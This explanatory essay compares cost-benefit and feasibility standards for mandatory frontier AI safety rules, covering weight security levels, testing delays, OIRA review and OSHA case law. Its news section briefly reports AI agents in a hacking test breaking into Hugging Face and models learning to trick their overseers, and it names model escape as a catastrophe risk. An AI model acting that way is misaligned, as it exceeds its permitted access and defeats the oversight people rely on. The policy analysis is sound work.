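# Cost-benefit or achievability: the standard for mandatory AI safety measures

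## What the choice of standard decides

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which most laws call frontier developers. The aim is to prevent catastrophes, and several American texts set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A government that requires safety measures needs a rule for how much to require. Under one rule, a measure is worth requiring if its benefits exceed its costs. Under another, developers must provide as much safety as the industry can technically and economically achieve. The two rules can lead to very different laws even when the facts are the same.

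For example, a statute that required developers to protect their model weights against theft by a foreign state would leave the required level of security unclear. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined five levels of security for AI developers, two of which concern states. A developer at Security Level 4 can probably stop the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, the kind that such groups can mount more than a hundred times a year. A developer at Security Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND's benchmarks include four independent layers of security for level 4 and eight for level 5.

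The gap between those levels is large. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The measures they propose include a network with no outside connection, buildings that follow US government rules for rooms holding secret intelligence, and a physical cap on how much data can leave the area where the weights are stored. Anything above the cap would travel on encrypted disks, which might rule out training a model across several sites.

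Experts disagree about whether all this is necessary and whether it would be enough. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that level 3 measures, which RAND designed against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, would keep out every attacker. Others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also said that its levels do not settle which outcome a developer should reach. A statute that only names the threat leaves that choice to whoever applies it.

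### The measures at issue

Security is one of six kinds of measure in the current proposals, and each has its own version of the problem.

- Testing. Developers or outside bodies check whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and whether its developer can control it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, included such assessments in their minimum standards. More realistic tests take longer and cost more.
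- Security. This covers the weights and also the research, software and data that would help a rival build a similar model.
- Safeguards on use. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its users or restrict who gets access. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range that runs from release without restriction to no release at all.
- Outside audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require one every year for large developers, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). How much auditors may see is a separate matter. Tests of a model's outputs alone miss risks, while deeper access creates security problems of its own.
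- Delay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor. Anthropic itself plans to try 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).
- A halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily stop work on certain other advanced models, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) describes.

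A legislator who has to choose between 14 days and 90, or who suspects that 200 would be better still, needs a standard. The choice of standard starts to matter when a government wants developers to do more than they already do. Laws that copy existing practice meet almost any standard, because developers can plainly achieve what they already do and the extra cost is small. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared American state bills with foreign rules and found that the modest versions, close to what the industry already did, became law, while more demanding bills failed to gain traction.

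In the United States, many people now do. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that employees at AI companies have since warned that the newest models are becoming too powerful to control and are learning to trick the people who oversee them. In September OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). In one exit poll from the midterm elections that followed, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

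None of this amounts to a catastrophe in the legal sense. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) found no case of widespread deaths or of damage above $1 billion in the incident reports that leading developers had disclosed. Legislators disagree about how much to require largely because they are trying to prevent a harm that has not happened yet.

### Four answers to "how much?"

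Under a cost-benefit test, a regulator requires a measure if its expected benefits to society exceed its costs, and tightens it until tightening it further would add more cost than benefit. The regulator calculates the expected benefit by multiplying the size of a harm by how much the measure reduces its probability. For example, a measure that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point has an expected benefit of $100 million a year.

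Under an achievability test, known in American law as feasibility, the regulator requires the strictest measure that the industry can technically carry out and economically survive, without weighing its costs against its benefits. A measure is technically feasible if the necessary methods exist or the regulator can expect them by the deadline. It is economically feasible if the industry as a whole would remain viable after paying for it, even if some firms would not.

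Two other standards are possible. One is to balance costs against benefits but favor safety, so that a developer may refuse a safeguard only if its cost far exceeds its benefit. Lawyers call that excess gross disproportion, and British safety law works this way. The other is to set a risk ceiling, a maximum permitted level of risk that applies whatever it costs to meet.

An example with invented numbers shows how far these can diverge. Suppose that the theft of a certain model would cause $10 billion of damage, and that its developer currently faces a 4.5% chance of theft each year. The expected loss is $450 million a year. The developer could add three safeguards, in this order:

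| Safeguard | Cost per year | Yearly chance of theft once in place | Expected harm avoided by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter access controls | $10 million | 1.5% | $300 million |
| Isolated storage for the weights | $50 million | 0.9% | $60 million |
| A network with no outside connection | $200 million | 0.5% | $40 million |

A cost-benefit test requires the access controls and the isolated storage but not the disconnected network, which would cost $200 million to avoid $40 million of harm. Economists insist on comparing marginal costs and benefits, meaning those of the next step only, because a package can seem to pass as a whole even when one step costs more than the harm it avoids. All three safeguards together cost $260 million and avoid $400 million of harm, but most of that benefit comes from the access controls, which the developer could buy alone for $10 million.

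An achievability test also requires the developer to build the disconnected network, provided that the industry can build such networks and stay in business after paying for them. The regulator needs to know that the network reduces risk, but does not have to quantify the damage.

When the balance is weighted towards safety, the answer depends on how heavily it is weighted. The network costs five times as much as the harm it avoids, so the developer may refuse to build it if the regulator treats a ratio of three as gross disproportion, but must build it if the regulator sets the threshold at ten.

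How strict a ceiling on residual risk (the risk that remains after safety measures are in place) is depends on where it is set. Even with all three safeguards, a 0.5% chance of theft remains each year. A ceiling of 0.1% would therefore forbid the developer to keep such a model until somebody finds a further safeguard. A ceiling of 2% would let the developer stop after the access controls, which is less than the cost-benefit test requires.

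A cost-benefit test can be stricter than an achievability test, which never requires a measure the industry could not survive. If the only adequate safeguard would bankrupt every developer but prevent harm greater than the industry's entire worth, only the cost-benefit test would require it. The obvious example is a permanent halt, which would end the industry.

Every standard short of a complete halt leaves some risk, and Amodei accepts this for AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as writing that people can never bring risks "to precisely zero" but can make them very small. The choice of standard decides how small. A cost-benefit standard requires reductions until the next one would cost more than it is worth, while an achievability standard requires them until the industry runs out of methods or money.

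### Who decides, and who must prove what

Debates about AI bills often treat three separate questions as one: how strict a requirement is, who decides whether a developer has met it, and who must prove what. As a result, "tough" can mean a demanding standard, a powerful regulator or a heavy burden of proof on the company.

The American proposals differ in who makes the decision. Under the bill from Sanders and Casar, Congress itself would decide that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, while licensed private verifiers would judge the safety practices of the largest developers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Anthropic's draft bill leaves the final decision to a court. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act against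 a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it.

Even a very strict standard does little if the auditor who applies it depends on the developer for the next contract. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that many early assessments called "external" were not. The developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, defined its scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

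The burden of proof can matter as much as the standard. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were debating whether to let the Secretary of Commerce request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which would make developers produce the evidence. To block a model under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Two laws could set the same level of acceptable risk and still lead to different outcomes when the evidence about a model is inconclusive. The model would stay in use if the government had to prove danger, but it would stay off the market if the developer had to prove safety, as developers presumably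 would under the authorization system in the Sanders and Casar bill.

"Reasonable steps" leaves the standard open, because a court could read it as requiring steps justified by a comparison of costs and benefits, or whatever steps a competent developer is able to take.

### Why AI makes the choice hard

One difficulty with applying an achievability test to frontier AI is that there are few developers. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. The test allows a measure that causes some firms to fail as long as the industry survives. That makes sense for an industry with hundreds of firms, but when there are only a handful, losing one or two could change the whole market. It is also unclear what these companies can afford, because they have both very large revenues and very large losses. Gupta, in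 *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 9% on the day it announced that it would put off training its next model until January. One day's trading proves little, since the company published much else at the same time, but the rise should make a regulator wary of assuming that delay is ruinous.

A cost-benefit test needs probabilities, and those available for AI risk are unreliable. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control, in which a model escapes human direction, and that methods for quantifying AI risk are immature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, a regulator needs to know the probability of catastrophe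 both with and without a given safeguard. Those two probabilities are harder to estimate than a single overall one, and people who agree on the overall danger may still disagree about both.

An achievability test avoids most of that, but some of the safeguards do not exist yet. In 2024 RAND called level 5 security "currently not possible". By August 2026 that had partly changed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes level 5 facilities that developers could build with proven technology, but only to run models that have finished training, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted access. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make level 5 possible for training and research by 2028 or 2029, but they still do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data before a model trains on it. Whether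 level 5 is "achievable" therefore depends on which activity the law covers and on the deadline, so two regulators applying the same test could reach opposite answers if one set the deadline at 2027 and the other at 2030.

Finally, delay causes losses that do not appear in any developer's accounts. Amodei expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, and delaying a model by a year delays those benefits by a year. Under a cost-benefit test, the lost benefits are a cost of the requirement, perhaps the largest one, while under an achievability test they count only if they threaten the industry's survival.

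His essay uses both standards in a single sentence, quoted by Common Dreams, which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Infeasibility alone would rule out a pause under an achievability test. Calling a pause undesirable is a claim about costs and benefits, and someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than he does could accept every benefit he lists and still want the pause.

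## How a cost-benefit test sets a requirement

A cost-benefit analysis of a safety rule compares the future with the rule to the future without it, which analysts call the baseline. They have to describe the baseline first, because they count only what the rule changes. If developers would all have tested a new model for two weeks anyway, a law that requires two weeks of testing has almost no costs or benefits. Analysts also have to forecast how the baseline will change over time. A company that tightens its security after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might keep it tight for years, or might relax it once a rival pulls ahead. An analyst who expects the company to relax its security will find far more benefit in a legal requirement.

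The next step is to list the alternatives, including stricter and looser versions of the same rule. In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated the net benefits of four versions of its plan for power plants, according to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026). The analyst can choose only among the listed options, so whoever writes the list has a good deal of influence over the result.

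On the cost side, the analyst adds up what developers spend on compliance, what the government spends on enforcement, and what everyone else loses because AI arrives later or does less. The terms are confusing because AI's lost benefits count as costs of the rule, and the AI harms that the rule prevents count as its benefits. Analysts can also easily overstate the loss from delay. People who wait three months for a new model still have the old one, so they lose only the new model's added benefit during that time.

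Putting each year's costs and expected benefits together gives the whole calculation:

Net benefit = the sum over all years t of [(p₀ − p₁) × L − C] / (1 + r)^t

Here p₀ is the chance of the harm in year t without the rule, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the loss if the harm happens, C is that year's cost, and r is the discount rate.

The discount rate converts future sums into today's money. Analysts use one because money in hand can earn a return and because people generally prefer good things sooner. For example, a rule might cost $100 million this year and avoid $300 million of expected harm in 20 years. That benefit is worth $166 million today at a 3% rate, so the rule passes, but only $78 million at 7%, so it fails. The rate matters much less for harms that could come within a few years.

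Discounting also affects the cost of delay. A one-off benefit of $100 billion that arrives a year late loses about $3 billion of its present value at a 3% rate and about $6.5 billion at 7%. A high rate therefore counts twice against a rule that slows AI now to prevent harm much later, because it lowers the present value of the harm and raises the cost of the delay.

### Choosing the strictness

Suppose a government is considering whether to require outside testing before each new model is released, and developers release one model a year. The harm it fears would cost $30 billion and has a 2% chance of happening each year under the baseline. Each week of waiting costs the public $20 million in delayed benefits. These figures are all invented.

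| Testing period | Cost of testing | AI benefits delayed | Yearly chance of harm | Expected harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $20 million | $40 million | 1.4% | $180 million | $120 million |
| 6 weeks | $60 million | $120 million | 0.9% | $330 million | $150 million |
| 26 weeks | $200 million | $520 million | 0.7% | $390 million | −$330 million |

On these figures, the government should require six weeks. Moving from two weeks to six adds $120 million in costs and $150 million in benefits, while moving from six to 26 adds $540 million in costs and only $60 million in benefits. If the government could pick any number of days, it would lengthen the period until one more day added as much cost as benefit, the point where marginal cost equals marginal benefit. That point may well not be six weeks, but an analyst who studied only these three options cannot tell.

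Two weeks of testing returns $3 of benefit for each $1 of cost, while six weeks returns about $1.80. But *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a guide from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), says agencies should compare net benefits, not ratios. A very cheap rule can have an excellent ratio and still produce very little benefit.

The result is sensitive to the cost of delay, which is probably the least certain of the costs. If a week of waiting cost $40 million instead of $20 million, the two-week period would have a net benefit of $80 million and the six-week period only $30 million, so the government should choose two weeks.

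Comparing one step at a time works well when each step costs more and achieves less than the one before, but some safeguards work only in combination. Disconnecting a network and banning disks each do little to protect a model's weights unless the other is also in place, because the weights can still leave over the network or on a disk carried out by staff. An analyst who judged each measure alone would reject both, and would have to treat the pair as a single step to see their value.

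### The value of a statistical life

When the harm includes deaths, the analyst needs a dollar value for preventing them to compare with the costs. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, the amount they count for one expected death avoided. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) currently sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has since raised it for inflation and rising incomes.

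Economists derive such figures from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk, for example when they choose a job or buy a safer product. Suppose that workers will accept $142 a year less for a job that lowers their yearly chance of death by 1 in 100,000. Together, 100,000 such workers give up $14.2 million and avoid one expected death. None of them has agreed to die for $14.2 million, and the figure does not measure what any particular person is worth.

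Many people dislike putting a price on life. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), suggests that this is why Congress largely kept the practice out of the Clean Air Act. The usual reply is that a regulator who refuses to name a figure still implies one. A regulator who requires a $5 million measure that saves one life but rejects a $50 million measure that saves another has valued a life at between $5 million and $50 million.

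Agencies do not have to use the same value of a statistical life. The Department of Homeland Security uses the Department of Transportation's figure, according to *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life* (Houser and Sunstein 2024). The Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the value for children but has since withdrawn that guidance, according to a Federal Register notice (2026).

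At $14.2 million per life, 50 deaths are valued at $710 million. The American texts that define a catastrophe as either 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage imply a value of about $20 million per life, if their drafters meant the two thresholds to be equivalent. A measure that cut the yearly chance of a 50-death attack by one percentage point would be worth about $7 million a year for the deaths alone, which would not buy much security at a frontier developer. The case for expensive measures depends on much larger disasters, and valuing those raises further problems.

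### The American machinery

In the United States, most cost-benefit analysis of federal rules happens because a president ordered it. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of a rule and adopt it only if they conclude that the benefits justify the costs. "Justify" is looser than "exceed" and leaves room for benefits that an agency cannot quantify. The order does not bind Congress, which could write a six-week testing period into a statute without a cost-benefit analysis. If Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to set the period instead, the order would apply as far as the statute allowed.

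The agency sends its draft rule and analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which has roughly 50 staff inside OMB. They collect objections from other departments and negotiate changes with the agency. OIRA can also return the rule, or the agency can withdraw it. If the rule clears review, the agency publishes the proposal and revises it in response to public comments. The most demanding requirements apply to rules that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or would materially harm some part of it. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) calls these rules "economically significant", and a compulsory delay for frontier models would very probably be one of them. Independent agencies, over which the president has less control, used to be outside this process but now have to take part under the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing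 Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025).

OMB tells agencies how to do the analysis in Circular A-4. Cordes (2026), one of the experts who reviewed a recent revision, describes it as a durable framework that has served six administrations. OMB issued the original in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023 with a version that lowered the default discount rate to 2%, recommended a global point of view and let agencies give extra weight to gains for poorer people (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke that version and bring back the one from 2003 (White House, 2025). A year later EPA (2026) was using the 2003 text and reporting its results at discount rates of 3% and 7%.

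For AI, the geographical scope may matter more than the discount rate. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and report foreign effects separately (Hay and Xie 2023). About one person in 24 lives in the United States. If a model helped somebody start a pandemic that killed people evenly around the world, the main total would include only about 4% of the deaths.

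OMB has a similar circular for the government's own spending, A-94, which it also revised in 2023. Robinson writes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that this revision was still in force after the White House had ordered the other circular's revision revoked. While that remains the case, officials could use the 2023 methods to value a secure government data center and the 2003 methods to value a rule requiring private developers to build the same thing.

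The January 2025 order added a requirement that agencies identify ten old regulations to eliminate for each new one. This requirement does not depend on what the new regulation achieves, so it could obstruct an AI rule even if the rule's net benefits were enormous.

Opponents can challenge a final rule in court, and they nearly always do if it is major. Judges may strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", so in practice the agency must give a sensible reason for each choice in its analysis. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, wrote in *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018) that an agency would struggle to defend valuing a statistical life at $1 million or $30 million. Courts require less when benefits are hard to measure. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a rule meant to help prevent financial crises, although the regulator had not quantified that benefit. The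 court said the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Sunstein thinks even a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive without such a figure. An agency defending a rule against AI catastrophes would presumably make the same argument, unless its statute required more attention to cost, as the Supreme Court found the statute in Michigan v. EPA (2015) did.

### Whether the process could stop an AI rule

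A study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2024 examined whether these hurdles could defeat a federal rule on frontier AI. Its author read widely in the literature on regulation, spoke to a few administrative lawyers, and considered everyone who could block a rule: the agency itself, its opponents inside and outside government, OIRA and the courts.

The study concluded that cost-benefit requirements were unlikely to stop a frontier AI rule. It reports that agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during OIRA review and that OIRA returns fewer than 1%. When a president badly wants a rule, OIRA's economists usually lose the argument. About 30% of rules challenged in court lose. Much of the cost-benefit analysis is superficial, and agencies often write it after settling on the rule. Only 37 of 167 economically significant rules sampled from 2015 to 2018 gave figures for at least some costs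 and some benefits.

If every major rule went to court, the two percentages would mean that about a third fail at one stage or the other. That overstates the danger from cost-benefit analysis, because agencies also withdraw rules for political reasons, and most lawsuits concern procedure and similar matters. But the figures leave out rules that an agency weakened or abandoned early because it expected trouble from OIRA. The author gave no estimate for these and described the whole understanding behind the study as rickety.

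The study is also more than two years old, and much has changed. Its $200 million threshold for significant rules came from a Biden order that President Trump has since revoked, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. Just before the study appeared, the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The author also noted that a second Trump administration might again cap the cost of regulation. The first caps may not have had much effect, but new ones could in theory make OIRA's review of costs a more serious obstacle, as could the ten-for-one rule. The main conclusion is still plausible for a rule that the president supports, but a rule that the White House merely tolerates now faces more obstacles than when the study was written.

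### The Hand formula

Courts apply a version of the same test without any regulator, after somebody has been hurt. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that the owner had a duty to take the precaution if its burden (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

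B < P × L

This simple form of the formula assumes that the precaution removes the risk completely. If it removes only part of the risk, P should be the reduction in probability. In the earlier example about stolen weights, a developer would be negligent for going without the isolated storage, because spending $50 million a year would have avoided $60 million of expected harm, but would not be negligent for going without the disconnected network.

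A court might use this formula when applying a statute that requires "reasonable steps", although American judges and juries seldom do the arithmetic. They more often ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and industry custom influences the answer.

The formula also works less well when the possible loss is very large, because it influences developers through the threat of damages, and a company can lose no more than it owns. If a developer worth $100 billion could cause $1 trillion of harm, it has a financial reason to take only about a tenth as much care as the formula requires. A regulator who applies the same test in advance avoids this problem, but has to estimate the probabilities for a whole industry with no accident to learn from.

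### The case for the test, and the objections

Sunstein and other defenders argue that the test exposes waste. If one rule costs $100 million for each death it prevents and another would cost $5 million, moving the money from the first to the second would save 20 lives for every one lost, but nobody would notice without working out both figures. They also argue that people judge risks by the examples that come to mind, so governments overreact to the latest disaster and neglect dangers that are undramatic or have not happened yet. A catastrophe caused by AI is one of these neglected dangers, and a cost-benefit test at least counts it.

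Fine particles in the air, for example, kill people through heart and lung disease, but almost nobody can point to a particular victim. When EPA tightened its limit in 2024, it announced that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and yield as much as $77 in health benefits for every $1 spent. Without those estimates, the public would have heard mainly about the cost to industry. According to Hubbell and Krupnick, reductions in these particles and ozone account for most of the benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades.

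Critics reply that a benefit without a dollar figure tends to count as zero, and EPA has since given them an example. In January 2026 newspapers reported that the agency would stop putting a value on the lives saved by reducing fine particles and ozone. EPA confirmed this in its analysis of a new rule for gas turbines, where it wrote that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" (PM2.5 means fine particles) until it has enough confidence in its models. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026) also reported that the agency would consider only the cost to industry. By EPA's account, that goes too far. The agency will still count emissions, and a spokesperson told Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) that it continues to consider the effects on health.

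Even so, the summary of the turbine analysis shows a net saving of $34 million to $87 million over eight years at the 3% rate. It puts no dollar value on health effects, although EPA acknowledges that some turbines will emit more nitrogen oxides. Richard Revesz, who ran OIRA under President Biden, said in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar amount. The omitted amounts can be very large. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the extra losses from air pollution at about $780 billion if EPA's repeal of its standards for cars and power plants stands.

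EPA says it stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles because its old estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that it still states costs in dollars although those are uncertain too. Their answer is persuasive, and the episode is a bad sign for AI rules. The evidence that fine particles kill people comes from decades of research on which federal agencies spent hundreds of millions of dollars. If that evidence is too uncertain to support a dollar figure, no estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe will qualify, and an AI rule would go to OIRA with a dollar figure for its costs but only a written description of its benefits.

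Defenders can point out that this misuses the test. Executive Order 12866, as quoted in OMB's *Draft Circular A-4* (2023), covers effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". An agency can also use break-even analysis, which calculates how large a risk reduction would have to be to justify the rule's cost. Environmental groups have argued, in a filing published by the Environmental Defense Fund, that the omission in the turbine rule is unlawful and arbitrary. The law firm writing on Mondaq considers the legal stakes smaller, because the Clean Air Act has its own tests and does not direct EPA to weigh costs against monetized health benefits. A new AI statute might not offer that protection if Congress left the standard open.

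Another objection is that the test adds up gains and losses but ignores who receives them. A rule fails if it costs a developer's shareholders and customers $2 billion and spares other people $1 billion of expected harm, even if those people never agreed to the risk and get nothing from the product. Defenders usually answer that taxes and transfers help the losers better, and that the executive order also tells agencies to consider distribution and equity. The first answer is weak for AI, because nobody can compensate the dead, and governments have no ready way to tax an American company to help people abroad who bear part of the risk. The second was stronger when the 2023 circular was in force, because the circular gave agencies a method for weighting gains and losses by income.

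Finally, officials can choose assumptions that produce the result they want. Sunstein describes a 2017 EPA proposal to count only the damage that a ton of carbon dioxide does inside the United States, which cut the figure from about $40 to between $1 and $6. He objected that the agency gave no explanation. An official who wanted to defeat the six-week testing period in the example above would only have to double the assumed cost of delay, and few people could prove the new figure wrong. But a published calculation at least shows critics which assumptions to challenge. Hubbell and Krupnick could go through EPA's reasons one by one because the agency had to write them down, and a court can do the same. That protection is weaker for AI because developers hold much of the evidence about costs and risks, and outsiders can check an assumption only if they can see the data behind it.

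## How an achievability test sets a requirement

The main American model for an achievability test is the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. For toxic substances at work, it requires the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set the limit that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a working life of exposure. Congress added the words about feasibility after Senator Peter Dominick warned that the original text could close every business in the country. Congress did not define them, and the courts took about ten years to settle what they require.

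OSHA now begins by showing that a substance poses a significant risk at the exposures the law currently permits. It then sets the most protective limit that employers can achieve, unless a weaker limit would remove the significant risk.

### Significant risk

The first step comes from *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers call the benzene case. Benzene causes leukemia. OSHA had little evidence about its effects at the existing limit of 10 parts per million, but it assumed that no exposure was safe and cut the limit to 1 part per million, the lowest it considered feasible. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four of the justices that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, so OSHA must show a significant risk before it regulates. Stevens refused to consider whether the limit was economically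 feasible because OSHA had not shown such a risk, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981).

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, he wrote, a reasonable person might well call that risk significant. He left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between those numbers, and allowed it to make cautious assumptions when scientists disagree.

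An achievability test therefore still needs some estimate of risk, though a rough one will do. OSHA has to show only that the risk is above a threshold, whereas a cost-benefit analyst has to know how much each further step reduces it. An AI regulator could struggle to produce even a rough estimate, because no historical data exist on models escaping human control. Congress could avoid the problem by declaring in the statute that frontier models pose a significant risk. Otherwise developers would probably argue, as the oil companies did about benzene, that the regulator hasn't shown the risk to be significant.

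### What "feasible" means

The lower courts disagreed about the second step. Some wanted OSHA to weigh costs against benefits in some way, while others accepted any limit that did not cause massive economic dislocation. The Supreme Court settled the dispute in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, which damages the lungs of textile workers. OSHA expected its new limit to cost the industry $656.5 million. The manufacturers argued that OSHA also had to show the benefits justified the cost.

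The Court disagreed. It held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already weighed the costs and benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. An agency that weighed them again might choose a weaker limit than Congress had ordered.

OSHA must still consider costs to tell whether an industry can bear them, but it may not reject a limit because the costs exceed the benefits. The commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA had previously weighed costs against benefits, but in *Sun Ship Inc* (1982) it recognized that the Supreme Court's reading of "feasible" ruled this out. Agencies that apply feasibility statutes often prepare a cost-benefit analysis anyway. According to the law review article *Feasibility Analysis and the Climate Crisis*, agencies regulating greenhouse gases set their limits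 by what is feasible and use cost-benefit analysis as a supplement.

The detailed test comes from *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), in which a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed OSHA's limit on lead in the air. OSHA had proposed 100 micrograms per cubic meter but adopted 50, according to the *Environmental Law Reporter*'s digest of the case. The court upheld most of the rule but told OSHA to reconsider whether some industries could comply. It also set out what OSHA must show to establish technical feasibility and economic feasibility.

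To show that a limit is technically achievable, OSHA needs to show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can meet it in most of its operations. OSHA may rely on a method that is still only an idea, if firms could refine and install it in time. It does not have to say which device will work, and it may require a level "never attained anywhere".

The economic part of the test protects the industry's competitive structure as well as its existence. A limit that drove out every firm but one could therefore fail even if that firm kept making the product.

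### What an industry can afford

OSHA uses two screening figures to apply the economic part. In its rule on hexavalent chromium, a cause of lung cancer, OSHA (2006) generally treated a limit as economically feasible if complying would cost an industry less than 1% of its revenue and less than 10% of its profits. It reasoned that fuel prices, rents and taxes often change a firm's costs by about 1% in a year, and industries survive those changes.

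When costs exceed these figures, OSHA can still impose the limit, but it looks more closely at the industry, especially at whether customers would keep buying at a higher price. *Equity and Feasibility Regulation* (Waisman 2016) describes how OSHA did this for electroplating, which uses chromium to coat metal. At a limit of 1 microgram per cubic meter, compliance would have cost the industry 2.7% of its revenue and 65% of its profits. OSHA doubted that this would eliminate electroplating. But firms would have had to raise prices almost three times as fast as usual to stay profitable, and the older and weaker ones might not have managed it. OSHA decided that such a limit could change the industry's competitive structure, and chose 5 micrograms instead.

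The chromium rule also allows a direct comparison with a cost-benefit test, because OSHA estimated both costs and benefits for six possible limits. Driesen (2011), in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, set the estimates side by side:

| Limit (micrograms per cubic meter) | Cost | Benefits with a dollar value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $1,762–1,815 million | $60–1,587 million |
| 0.5 | $996–1,033 million | $57–1,496 million |
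| 1 | $552–570 million | $53–1,382 million |
| 5 | $273–282 million | $36–896 million |
| 10 | $165–170 million | $25–584 million |
| 20 | $109–112 million | $13–288 million |

At the low end of the benefit range, each of these limits costs more than it gains. At the high end, the best limit is 1 microgram, with a net benefit of about $800 million. A regulator maximizing net benefits would have had to pick a point within this very wide range, and that choice would have decided the limit. OSHA got a fairly clear answer by using the achievability test instead.

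That answer depended on the electroplaters' finances, though. OSHA set one limit for nearly everyone who worked with chromium, so richer industries that could have met a stricter one did not have to. A group of public health advocates asked a federal appeals court to make OSHA set separate limits for different industries, but the court left the decision to the agency.

### Copying the best performers

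Other statutes use an achievability test without the word "feasible". Several environmental laws require the "best available technology", and Waisman notes that lawyers commonly read them as requiring the same kind of analysis. The simplest version of the test requires other firms to match those that already do best.

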